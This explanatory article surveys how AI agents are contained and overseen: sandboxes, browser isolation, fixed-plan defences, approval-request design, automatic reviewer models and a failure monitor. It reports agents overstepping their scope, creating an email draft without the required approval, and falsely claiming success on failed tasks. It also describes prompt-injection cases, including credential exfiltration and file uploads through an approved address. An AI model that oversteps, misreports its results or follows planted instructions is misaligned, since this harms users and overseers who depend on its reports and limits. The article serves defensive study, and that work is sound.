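Browsers have long kept websites apart so that a page from one site can't read the user's data on another. Trail of Bits treats each site as a separate trust zone for this reason. An agent working across tabs can weaken this separation, because it can read something on one site and type it into another.

Brave, a browser company, responded by giving its agent a separate profile. Brave says that cookies, sign-ins and other site data do not pass between this profile and the user's normal one. An attacker who takes control of the agent therefore cannot reach a bank session open in the user's normal profile. According to Brave's help page, the feature is available first in Nightly, the company's test version, to people who switch it on.

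Chrome instead keeps its agent to sites relevant to the task. Google's *Chrome Security* describes this limit as an extension of the browser's existing separation between sites. While booking a hotel, the agent should therefore be unable to use the user's webmail, even if the user is signed in to it. But the system has to decide which sites are relevant, and webmail becomes relevant if the user asks the agent to fetch the confirmation from their inbox. Brave's separation doesn't depend on this judgement, but the user has to sign in more often. Chrome's agent can sign in to sites through Google Password Manager with the user's permission, according to Google's *The new era of browsing*.

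OpenAI has loosened the limits on its agent over time. In OpenAI's Atlas browser, the agent could not download files, run code in the browser or reach the rest of the computer. *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* also describes a mode in which the agent worked without the user's logins. OpenAI scheduled Atlas to stop working in August 2026, and its *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* directs users to the ChatGPT desktop app, listing downloads and account login among the improvements. These make the agent more useful, since it can now save a hotel confirmation, for example, but they also remove two protections that Atlas users could rely on.

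In Microsoft's 2025 preview, the agent's separate account and desktop also let Windows distinguish its actions from the user's. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) lists six personal folders the agent could ask to use: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. The user could set access to "always allow", "never allow" or "ask every time", but one setting covered all six folders. Someone who wanted the agent to use a travel folder inside Documents therefore had to give it access to all six. The agent could also use programs installed for everyone on the PC and any folder shared by all the PC's accounts.

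Execution Containers include a newer version of this separate session, which also keeps the agent from accessing the user's clipboard, keyboard and mouse. Microsoft planned for the first release to support only sessions without a visible desktop, which would not help an agent that has to click through a booking site. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* describes an arrangement closer to Cowork's, where the agent runs in the user's own session and its tools and code can run in containers.

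### What stays within reach during the booking

The table applies each design to the hotel task. It assumes that the user grants what the task needs and nothing more.

| Design | Files | Logins | Network addresses | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary server container or remote browser | Files from the session and any the user uploads | Sites the user signs in to there; services linked to the account | Ordinary websites, in a remote browser | The agent pays for a non-refundable room, and the confirmation never reaches the travel folder |
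| Operating-system sandbox | Reads widely; writes in one folder | Any saved in a file the agent can read | None until the user allows some | The booking fails for lack of a connection, or the agent overwrites an older confirmation |
| Virtual machine (Cowork) | Connected folders, at the chosen level | The session's own token; services the user has connected | Those on the approved list | A script damages the travel folder; a booking made in the user's own browser happens outside the virtual machine |
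| Separate browser profile | Little change, since a profile mainly separates site data | Only sites the user signs in to in that profile | Any website, unless the browser adds a limit | The agent joins a loyalty programme or books the wrong dates |
| Windows agent account (2025 preview) | Six personal folders, if the user agrees; shared folders | Those set up in the agent's account | No limit from the account itself | The agent changes a document that has nothing to do with travel |

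### Access that the user has granted

Most of the mistakes in the last column use access that the booking needs anyway. An agent that can pay for a refundable room can also pay for a non-refundable one, and the kernel can't distinguish the two payments. It also can't detect that an agent has read the 200-euro limit as a price per night or reported a pending request as a confirmed booking. A sandbox is most effective against destructive slips outside the permitted folders. It also stops some overreach and limits what planted instructions can achieve, but it does almost nothing against unvoiced assumptions and false reports.

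A sandbox can block some harmful actions even when the model fails to recognize them. In February 2026 an Anthropic researcher, in a planned internal exercise, tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work. One of its steps sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Anthropic ran the prompt 25 times, and Claude sent the credentials 24 times. Because the instruction came from the user, the model had no obvious reason to treat it as an attack. Blocking unknown addresses, or keeping the credentials out of the agent's reach, would have stopped the attack every time. The exercise tested only one prompt, written to deceive, so the result is weak evidence about attacks in general.

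A sandbox that blocks unapproved addresses can still let data out through approved ones, as Anthropic learned from an outside report on Cowork. Cowork has to connect to Anthropic's servers, so their address was on the approved list. Hidden instructions in a file in the user's folder led Claude to upload other files from that folder to an attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy allowed the upload because it went to an approved address. Anthropic wrote that the sandbox "worked perfectly" even though the data was exfiltrated.

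Anthropic had thought of the list as a filter for destinations. It now assumes that each entry gives access to every function available at that address. To close this gap, it added a check that rejects any request to its servers that doesn't carry the session's own token, such as one using an attacker's key.

A similar fix is harder for someone else's website. If the user allows a booking site so that the agent can compare rooms, the agent may also be able to message hotels, post reviews or cancel another trip. If the user allows webmail so that the agent can fetch the confirmation, the agent can also send mail. A read-only connection to the mailbox would be safer where one exists. Anthropic similarly says that an agent with read-only access to a database is suitable for far more uses than one that can change records.

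### What isolation hides

Companies often install security software that monitors the programs on each computer for signs of an attack. When Anthropic showed Cowork to corporate security teams, they asked why this software couldn't monitor the agent. The virtual machine that contained Claude also kept the software out, so all the activity inside appeared as one opaque process. Anthropic lets administrators collect event logs afterwards, but concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring. According to Anthropic's guide for administrators, Cowork's activity does not appear in the company's audit logs either. A private user's antivirus program presumably can't monitor activity inside the virtual machine either.

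Better records from the agent can make up for some of this. OpenAI found that ordinary security software could show that Codex had changed a file or tried to open a connection, but not why. Its engineers therefore record the user's prompts, the approvals, the results of each tool and every connection that the network rules allowed or refused. An AI system compares these records with the alerts and passes its analysis to the security team. Few people at home have anything comparable to make up for this drawback of isolation.

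### Fixing the plan before the agent reads anything

All these boundaries let the agent choose its next step based on whatever is on the screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that restricts this choice by writing the complete plan before it looks at any web page, so text on a page can't add a step to the plan.

One model, the planner, sees only the user's request and writes a short program containing every step and alternative it expects to need. A second model looks at the screen and answers the program's questions, such as where the search button is or whether a cookie banner covers the page. Ordinary software runs the program and follows the branch that fits each answer, without showing the planner the screen or the answers.

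To book the hotel, the program might open a booking site, look for a refundable room, check the total and pay if it is under 200 euros. Otherwise it would return to the list. If a fake guest review contains an instruction to open the user's mail, the model that reads the screen might be misled, but the program has no step for opening mail, so the agent won't open it.

The plan has to cover everything the agent might encounter. On OSWorld, the desktop benchmark, the average plan had 213 lines of code, 41 tool calls and 40 branches. Roughly half of each plan was alternatives that a given run never used. Plans for AgentDojo, a benchmark where agents use clearly defined functions such as "send email", needed only about five calls and four branches. Results also depended heavily on the planner's instructions. The system solved 35 of 60 tasks within three attempts when the researchers told the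 planner to observe the screen, verify its assumption and only then act, compared with 11 without that guidance.

The researchers report that the design keeps up to 57% of a leading model's performance. That figure comes from 109 tasks and counts a task as solved if any of five separate plans succeeds. With one plan per task, the system solved 31 of the 109, or 28%. The difference matters outside a benchmark, which can reset the computer after a failed attempt. A traveller who retries a hotel booking after a wrong payment may end up with two rooms. Foerster and colleagues suggest producing several plans in parallel and choosing among them. The five-plan score is an upper limit for this approach because it assumes the choice is always right.

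Newer models would probably do better, because results depended mostly on the planner and all the planners in the study date from 2025 or earlier. The protected agent uses 1.88 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) as the unprotected one, which is a moderate increase.

Even with a better planner, some flexibility will be hard to recover. If the booking site asks for proof of identity and no branch covers it, the run fails, whereas an ordinary agent might have adapted or asked the user. Vague requests make this worse because the planner has to allow for many more starting points. The design works least well when the untrusted content contains the next steps, as when a user asks the agent to follow the check-in instructions in an email from the hotel.

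The user can inspect a fixed plan before the agent acts. But few travellers could check 213 lines of code, so they would need a plain-language summary and some reason to trust it. Chrome uses only part of this approach. Google Cloud says that CaMeL, the earlier system that Foerster and colleagues adapted, partly inspired a second model in Chrome that checks proposed actions without seeing the page.

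Web pages can still influence which planned branch the program follows. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering, and they demonstrated it with advertisements disguised as cookie banners and with images altered to mislead the model that reads the screen. They tried comparing the screen with the page's underlying code and consulting a second model, but neither defence stopped the attacks reliably. The attacker can use only steps that are already in the plan, but those steps can include payment. In the hotel task, a false "free cancellation" label could send the program down the branch that pays for the room.

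## Which actions should wait for the user's approval?

An approval request can stop a wrong payment that a sandbox would let through. But each request interrupts the user, and people who get too many may stop reading them. Developers therefore need a rule for which actions should wait for approval.

### Four rules in use

The simplest rule is to ask about every action that could change something. Claude Code worked this way at launch. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. ChatGPT's chat mode asked before every action that needed a permission, and the researchers found no way to approve any of these actions in advance. In the hotel task, a strict version of this rule would produce dozens of requests, mostly about dates, filters and cookie banners.

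Other products ask before certain categories of action, such as payments in ChatGPT's cloud browser and messages or web forms in Gemini in Chrome. This works only if the software can recognise the category. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had a language model read the descriptions of an agent's tools and label what each tool could do, such as spend money or delete something. On 100 tools that Yan had not used to refine the model's instructions, its action labels fully matched human annotators' labels 69% of the time. In a simulation where the user had forbidden one type of action, the system failed to stop 14% of the tools that could perform that action and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Clicks on a web page are probably harder to sort than tools, because a tool comes with a description and a button may just read "Continue".

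A third approach is to estimate the risk of each action. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common version that considers how much damage an action could do and whether the user could undo it. The system blocks the most dangerous actions, allows low-risk ones and sends the rest to the user. Claude Code's auto mode is similar but sends doubtful actions to an automatic reviewer instead. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reading and searching need no review, and neither do edits inside the project folder, because version control lets the user inspect them later. Commands, web requests and changes elsewhere on the disk need review. In one incident that led to these rules, a user told an agent to "cancel my job", and it tried to delete the job whose name matched best, which could have been someone else's.

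The fourth rule is to ask once for each site or application. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a guide to Codex, lists visiting a new website among the actions that need approval. Codex users can hand that decision to an automatic reviewer, but they still have to approve each desktop application themselves. This rule produces few requests because it covers only access, as a sandbox's list of approved addresses does, and not what the agent does afterwards.

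| Rule | Example | Requests during the hotel task | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | Claude Code at launch, except for reading files | Dozens | The user approves the payment without reading it |
| By category | Gemini in Chrome | A few, for the booking form and the payment | The software puts an action in the wrong category |
| By estimated risk | Claude Code's auto mode | Perhaps one, for the payment | The model underestimates the risk |
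| Once per site or application | Codex's browser | One for each new site | The agent does something harmful on an approved site |

Many products combine these rules. ChatGPT's cloud browser, for example, asks about each new site by default and again before a payment.

A permission setting does not always do what its name suggests. Claude's chat app offered three settings for each permission: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". Michael and Roesner chose "Needs approval", yet Claude created an email draft without asking and explained that it had inferred permission from their prompt. They could prevent this only by cutting off the tool. They also found no permission settings for the remote browser in ChatGPT's agent mode, which opened Gmail without asking, although the chat mode asked first. Both companies have since changed their products, so these faults may be gone.

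### When a request is worth the interruption

Whether to ask depends on four quantities. Let p be the chance that the proposed action is wrong, d the chance that the user notices the error when asked, L the loss if the action goes ahead, and c the cost of the interruption. Without a request, the expected loss is p × L. With a request, the user stops a share d of the errors, so the expected loss falls to p × (1 − d) × L, but the user pays c every time. The request therefore saves p × d × L on average, and the agent should ask when

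p × d × L > c

This is a simple version of the weighing of benefits against errors and interruptions that Horvitz proposed in 1999.

Suppose a wrong booking costs the user 150 euros, 2% of the agent's bookings are wrong, and the user would notice four out of five errors. Suppose also that an interruption takes about 90 seconds, which costs 0.50 euros if the user's time is worth 20 euros an hour. The table compares this booking with a file rename and with the same booking when the user is tired of approval requests.

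| Proposed action | p | d | L | p × d × L | Ask if c is 0.50 euros? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booking, attentive user | 2% | 0.8 | 150 euros | 2.40 euros | Yes |
| File rename, attentive user | 2% | 0.8 | 2 euros | 0.03 euros | No |
| Booking, tired user | 2% | 0.1 | 150 euros | 0.30 euros | No |

With the attentive user's figures, asking for approval is worthwhile only if the possible loss is more than about 31 euros. For the 150-euro booking, it is worthwhile only if the user would notice at least one in six errors.

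The booking is equally risky whether the user is tired or attentive, but asking the tired user for approval is no longer worthwhile. Skipping the request leaves an expected loss of 3 euros. The maker would then have to either reduce the risk another way, such as with a spending limit on the card, or send fewer trivial requests so that the user reads the important ones.

This decline in attention as requests pile up is called approval fatigue, and it makes each request cost more than the time it takes. If ten requests about file names reduced d from 0.8 to 0.4, the booking request would be worth 1.20 euros instead of 2.40. Each of the ten would cost the user 0.12 euros in lost protection, plus 0.50 for the interruption. A system that asks about everything can therefore be less safe than one that asks rarely.

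The rules in use account for only some of these quantities. A category rule uses the type of action as a rough guide to L, so it treats a 5-euro payment like a 500-euro one. A risk estimate can include the amount and whether the user could get the money back. Approval by site ignores L once the agent has access. None of the four rules adjusts for how attentive the user still is.

It's also risky to let the agent supply the numbers. If the room is refundable, a wrong booking might take only 5 euros' worth of trouble to cancel, and the approval request would be worth 0.08 euros. But the agent may have misread the cancellation terms, which is one of the errors the request should catch. Similarly, an agent that has misread the 200-euro limit as a nightly limit has no reason to think its booking is wrong.

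The formula treats each action separately, but an early mistake can spoil everything that follows. If the agent enters the wrong dates, every price it compares afterwards is useless, so L grows until someone notices. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) worked out where to place checks in a long task to minimise the expected time spent confirming, finding and correcting errors, and redoing work. They then had 48 people supervise agents both with these checks and with a single check at the end. The intermediate checks cut average completion time by 13.54%, and 39 of the participants preferred them. Zhou and colleagues cite agents that got only about 30% of multi-step tasks right. Current agents make fewer mistakes, so p is lower and the best number of checks is probably smaller.

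### What a 93% approval rate shows

How well requests work depends heavily on d. The best-known evidence about d is that users approved 93% of requests in Claude Code, which Anthropic connects with approval fatigue. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the rate had reached 97% by August 2026, which again suggests that many people click without reading.

You can learn very little about d from the approval rate alone. If 2% of requests are wrong, a user who catches every error approves 98% of requests, while a user who reads nothing approves 100%. In this example, users who approved 93% would have refused more requests than were wrong, perhaps because they had changed their minds about what they wanted.

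Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. People may well read plans more carefully, but a plan also contains more that someone might want to change, so the comparison has the same weakness.

To measure d, researchers have to know which requests are wrong, and the surest way is to plant one. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

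At 17%, the request for the 150-euro booking would be worth 0.51 euros, barely more than the interruption costs, and at 5% it would be worth 0.15 euros. A hotel guest would probably do better than these testers, because a price is easier to judge than a command and the guest's own money is at stake, while the testers had nothing to lose in their test environment. The decline over a session fits approval fatigue, although testers who got through 50 requests may have clicked quickly from the start. Anthropic also published the result to justify a product change. In August it stopped making manual approval the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most Claude apps. Even so, this experiment is much better evidence of inattention than the approval rate is.

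Experienced users seem to rely less on approving actions and more on interrupting the agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among people with around 750 sessions. Experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for newer users. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it stops.

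Anthropic takes this as a sign that people move from approving each step to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary. This is plausible, but an interruption does not always mean the user has caught an error. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, and someone who approves every step has less need to interrupt.

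The habit may not suit other kinds of work either. Programmers can test code before they release it and often reverse a bad change, but someone booking a trip can't test a payment before making it. Interrupting helps only if the user reacts before the damage is done, and the September deletion took less than two minutes.

A more selective rule might need few requests. In the same study, Anthropic had Claude classify nearly a million actions by agents that other companies and developers had built on its models, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Asking about those alone would mean one request for every 125 actions. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, so the share is probably higher for agents that book rooms and send messages. Based partly on this study, Anthropic argues that regulators should not require people to approve every action. Anthropic has a commercial interest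 in that position because it sells agents, but the decision rule leads to the same conclusion.

### Do people catch more when they get fewer requests?

If fatigue were the only problem, people should catch more errors when they get fewer requests. Yan tested three systems on 113 people who did not work in software. The participants supervised a simulated agent through a day of email, travel and errands. Eleven of the agent's 18 actions were necessary for the tasks, and the other seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

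One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a model let some actions through and referred the rest to the user, including all seven that went too far. The third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information.

| System | Requests per person | Unwanted actions blocked | Total time spent |
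|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
| A model passes on some actions | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| The user's own rules by category | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 seconds |

The people who wrote their own rules blocked the fewest unwanted actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the task, and they approved two thirds of the unwanted actions they saw. The group that decided on every action approved only 40%. Perhaps people who had written rules felt they had already dealt with the danger, but the experiment can't confirm this.

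Some of these approvals may have been sensible. Yan counted a call to the airport to confirm the flight as going too far, and nearly everyone allowed it. But people who had written their own rules also approved a public post announcing their trip more often, 48% of the time compared with 21%. Yan recruited extra people for that group after the random assignment, and its difference from the second group was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Eighteen requests may also be too few to cause much fatigue. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that making fewer requests is enough to make people careful.

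### What a usable request contains

People can't catch an error that the approval request doesn't show. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the request showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the script run.

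*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives a harder example. A user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. Planted instructions lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into report.csv. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and file name look right, so the user can recognise the problem only by connecting the request with the original instruction and the earlier step of copying the full rows.

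The researchers asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. The requests came in four formats. The first and shortest gave only a brief description of the action. The second added the exact details, such as the file and recipient. The third also showed the user's original instruction and a log of every step. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but put the consequence in one statement, with links to the steps behind it.

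| Request | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| With exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| With instruction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| With the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Stating the consequence may have helped further, but with only 20 people per version, the difference between the last two could be due to chance. When an unsafe action depended on several earlier steps, stating the consequence did not help. These rates probably overstate how well users judge requests in practice, because people check more carefully when they know that many requests are bad than when they see a bad one once a month.

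For the hotel booking, replacing the brief description with the fullest request would raise d from 0.45 to about 0.76, which is worth another 0.92 euros. The extra 17 seconds of reading cost about 0.09 euros at 20 euros an hour. The longer request also led people to refuse more safe actions, but a wrongly refused booking would have to cost the user more than 14 euros to cancel out the gain. For a file rename, the extra detail would save about a cent, which is less than the cost of the reading time.

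A usable request for the hotel might read: "Pay 186 euros to the hotel for two nights, 14 to 16 May. You asked for a refundable room under 200 euros. You can cancel free of charge until 12 May. After that you lose the full amount." It shows what will change and whether the user can undo it, and it repeats the user's own words so that they can compare the booking with what they asked for. Hossain and colleagues also recommend taking the details from a record of what the agent is about to do, instead of from the agent's description. If the price changes after the user has agreed, the system should ask again.

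The user also needs options besides yes and no. When asked to approve a hotel booking, they should be able to change the room, open the page to check the terms, or make the payment themselves. If the only alternative to approving is to stop the task, a busy user has a reason to accept a booking that is nearly right.

### What users want to approve

In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), Pochampally, An and Chen asked 20 computer science students to complete five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run commands, handle files and send messages. After each task, the students rated from 1 to 5 how much they wanted the agent to ask before acting. Sending an email to a professor scored 4.65, while the other four tasks scored between 2.40 and 2.85.

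The task with the highest stakes, checking which version of an assignment to submit, got the lowest score. In that task the agent only identified the file, and the students could look at it before acting. The email went to another person, and nobody could take it back. Pochampally and colleagues therefore suspect that people care most about actions that are irreversible and visible to others, but acknowledge that the two tasks also differed in other ways. Everyone did the tasks in the same order, and this version of OpenClaw sent the email without showing it first, which probably raised the email task's score.

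All 20 students named the missing confirmation as the riskiest part of the email task, even though most thought the email was adequate or good. One had told the agent to send the email but still expected to review it first, in case they needed to add or remove context. When asked what safeguards they wanted, 15 chose better previews and 13 chose stronger confirmation prompts. In another task, eight were surprised that the agent had saved a schedule to their folder. For a harmless file like that, a notice afterwards would probably be enough.

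A second study suggests that people want to keep checking an AI's work even when they trust it. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*, Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (2026) showed 56 people an AI's answers to questions about short videos and asked how they would use the AI for a similar task in future. Across 392 trials, they chose to use it and verify the result 58.7% of the time, to reject its help 29.1% of the time and to delegate fully 12.2% of the time. Even when they rated their trust as high, they chose to keep some control in 79.3% of cases.

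The participants in that study did not approve any actions, and their choices had no consequences, so Chiatti and colleagues measured only intentions. Participants also became more willing to delegate over just seven trials, but the researchers can't tell whether this came from experience, comfort or tiredness. An intention to verify is similar to choosing "ask" in Yan's experiment, where people kept the right to decide and then approved most of the actions they had not asked for.

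## Can a second model do the approving?

Some agent developers have responded to users approving actions inattentively by having a second model review the actions instead. A model's attention doesn't decline over a long session, and the user can do something else while the agent works.

Many users had already found ways to avoid approval requests. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizeable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI pre-approved every command beginning with "python", which lets the agent run almost any program. Anthropic reports that about a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off. An automatic reviewer adds a check for these users, but it may replace a better one for someone who reads every request carefully.

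### How Auto-review decides

OpenAI added Auto-review to Codex in April 2026. Anything the agent's sandbox permits still runs without review. If an action would cross the sandbox boundary, for example by reaching a blocked address or changing a file outside the agent's folder, the request goes to a second Codex agent instead of the user. According to OpenAI, this reviewer receives the user's messages, the main agent's visible updates, relevant tool calls with their results, and the exact action proposed, but not the main agent's hidden reasoning.

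The reviewer weighs the user's intent, the environment, the security policy and the likely harm. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* explains that the reviewer can approve low-risk actions, and high-risk ones if the user has authorised them clearly enough. When it refuses, it gives the main agent its reasons, and the main agent must find a materially safer way or ask the user. Three refusals in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews, end the agent's turn. The user can overrule a refusal for one more attempt, but the reviewer checks that attempt too and may refuse again.

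Trębacz and colleagues use a separate model call to review actions because the main agent's training rewards finishing the task, which pushes it to treat the sandbox boundary as an obstacle. They illustrate the reviewer's effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, and each of the other 720 would have interrupted a user who approved actions by hand. The reviewer approved 713 and refused 7. After four of the refusals the agent continued in a safer way, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

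The user therefore answered 3 requests instead of 720. The proportions depend on the work and on how the sandbox is set up. The example doesn't show how many of the 713 approvals were mistakes, or what went wrong among the 9,280 actions that nobody reviewed.

Codex still asks the user before the agent controls a desktop application, so Auto-review removes fewer interruptions when the agent works through the screen. It also checks little of what happens inside the boundary. In the hotel task, the reviewer might decide whether the agent may open an unfamiliar booking site, but it would not check every room the agent selects there.

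### How many mistakes get through

In a sample of OpenAI's internal Codex work from March 2026, Auto-review approved 99.1% of the requests that users had approved. This measures how rarely the reviewer blocks actions that users want. It may have been right to refuse some of the other 0.9%, since users approve dangerous requests too.

Real work at OpenAI contained too few dangerous actions to measure safety, so the company created artificial cases in which the agent went too far by transferring data, weakening security or doing something irreversible. Auto-review refused 90.3% of these actions.

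Anthropic reports that auto mode, Claude Code's automatic reviewer, catches about 83% of overeager actions. The figure comes from 52 real actions in Anthropic employees' sessions. In each case, an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards.

The two results don't show that OpenAI's reviewer is better. One company generated its cases and the other collected them from real work, and each used its own definition of going too far. With only 52 cases, Anthropic's true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%, a range that includes OpenAI's result.

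Part of Anthropic's miss rate comes from a choice to reduce interruptions. Auto mode first applies a fast filter. Anthropic found that this filter missed 6.6% of the overeager actions and wrongly flagged 8.5% of ordinary ones. A slower model call then reconsiders the flagged actions. This second check cut wrongly blocked actions to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but was wrong about what the user had agreed to. For example, it treated a request to "clean up" a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. In the hotel task, the reviewer could similarly mistake "go ahead and book it" for consent to a non-refundable rate.

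Anthropic also ran auto mode on the 1,053 dangerous commands it had planted among its paid testers' approval requests. Auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%), while the testers had refused 13.6%. Auto mode's performance did not decline as sessions got longer. The testers had refused only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode let through, so requiring both to approve would have blocked only those 6 more. A person with their own money or files at stake might catch more.

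Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the sessions, and because users chose their own mode, the two groups may have been doing different work.

### When the user leaves out a limit

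Both companies' reviewers did much worse in an independent test reported in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). The test gave three programming agents 128 maintenance tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete leftover files from a range of experiments without saying whose. The correct answer allowed only the user's own files, but the agent proposed deleting someone else's and the reviewer approved.

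Claude Code's reviewer approved 13 of the 24 out-of-scope actions its agent proposed, and Codex's approved 78 of 84. The researchers had set up Codex to send more actions to its reviewer than it normally would. Across the three products, 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned, so a careful person with the same information might have approved many of them too.

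Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating the permitted limits and had the reviewers judge the same actions again. Misses fell sharply, and the reviewers blocked fewer legitimate actions. A stronger model did not consistently help.

| Reviewer | Actions it should have stopped | Let through, per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-review (OpenAI) | Artificial cases of overreach | 10 |
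| Auto mode (Anthropic) | 52 real cases of overreach | 17 |
| Auto mode (Anthropic) | 1,053 planted dangerous commands | 11 |
| Auto-review (Yang and colleagues) | 84 out-of-scope actions, limits unstated | 93 |
| Auto-review (Yang and colleagues) | The same 84, limits stated | 20 to 26 |
| Auto mode (Yang and colleagues) | 24 out-of-scope actions, limits unstated | 54 |
| Auto mode (Yang and colleagues) | The same 24, limits stated | 8 |

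Some of Codex's remaining misses came from how it combines authorisation with risk. In one run with the limits stated, its reviewer rated 30 actions as poorly authorised but only moderately risky and approved 16 of them, usually giving small scale or reversibility as a reason.

Stating the limits helped the agents even more than the reviewers. When the three agents repeated all the tasks with the extra sentence, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. But the researchers took those sentences from the answer key, which made them more complete than most users' instructions would be.

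A second model reviewing the hotel booking would have the same problem with "under 200 euros". It gets the same request as the agent and may make the same guess about whether the limit is per night. It can correct the agent's reasoning, but it has no more information about what the user wants.

A reviewer sometimes can't tell what a command will do, even when the user's request is clear. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two commands that Claude Code's auto mode allowed because the user had asked for exactly those. One copied a project to a staging folder, where developers check software before release, but also replaced its source code with a comment. The other updated a database but also deleted three of its tables. When a reviewer received a short report of the changes each command made in a sandbox, it blocked both, and the agent completed the tasks safely.

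A trial run like this might have revealed the links that led the September script into the developer's working project. It seems less likely to help with the hotel payment, because a booking site offers no disposable copy for testing the payment.

### Reviewers in consumer browsers

In August 2026, Anthropic added the same type of reviewer to Claude in Chrome. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, the reviewer compares actions such as opening a new site or typing into a page with the user's original request, and blocks any that don't match. This is the default in the newer side panel. If the reviewer keeps blocking actions, Claude goes back to asking the user about each step. Anthropic still advises people to stay close, or to switch to manual approval, when a task involves money, messages sent in their name or important files.

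*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes Google's equivalent, the User Alignment Critic. It runs after the main model has chosen an action and vetoes the action if it doesn't serve the user's goal. The main model then gets feedback and can try again, or return control to the user after repeated failures. The critic receives only a description of the action, not the web page, so text on the page can't influence it directly.

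The missing context matters for a hotel booking. The critic could probably stop a click that leads to an unrelated site, but a click on "Reserve" fits the user's goal whether or not the room is refundable. Chrome therefore doesn't rely on the critic for payments. Berschadski (2026) writes in *Future Mode Part 2* that auto browse stops for explicit human approval before a financial transaction.

OpenAI also leaves payment approval to the user. In November 2026 it began offering some subscribers in the United States ChatGPT Wallet, which lets its Dots agents pay for purchases such as hotel rooms. According to OpenAI, the user reviews the merchant, items, total and card before each payment, then authorises it with a face or fingerprint scan. That list does not include cancellation terms, so a traveller would need to check them separately.

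Anthropic's published tests of its browser reviewer measure resistance to attacks, and Parker gives no accuracy figures for Google's reviewer. The results from programming agents are therefore the best available guide to how many ordinary mistakes such reviewers catch, though only a rough one.

### Alarms that don't depend on the agent's report

Approving single actions can't reveal that a whole task is going badly. In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) built a monitor to detect this and tested it on an agent attempting 361 OSWorld tasks. The agent fully solved 290. It claimed success in 64 of its 71 failures, and 61 of those claims mentioned no obstacle. In six other failures it ran out of steps, and in one a content filter stopped it. The agent could have declared failure at any point, but it never did in about 9,100 model calls.

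The agent often flagged problems during its runs. In one failed run, it wrote that it had "been going in circles" before reporting that it was done. Overall, about one in five of its success claims was false.

CURA ignores the final claim and uses records that the surrounding software can collect. At each step, it measures how much text the model produced, how long the step took, how the screen changed and whether the agent had been there before. It also searches the agent's working notes for phrases such as "different approach" and "not working". It combines these into a score, S, which is higher when the step looks less like those in successful runs. The monitor keeps a running total, W:

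W(now) = max(0, W(before) + S − 0.5)

A series of suspicious steps makes the total grow, and ordinary steps bring it back towards zero. The alarm goes off when the total reaches a threshold. Kumar and colleagues set the threshold using only successful runs, so that, with 95% confidence, at most a tenth of such runs would cause a false alarm.

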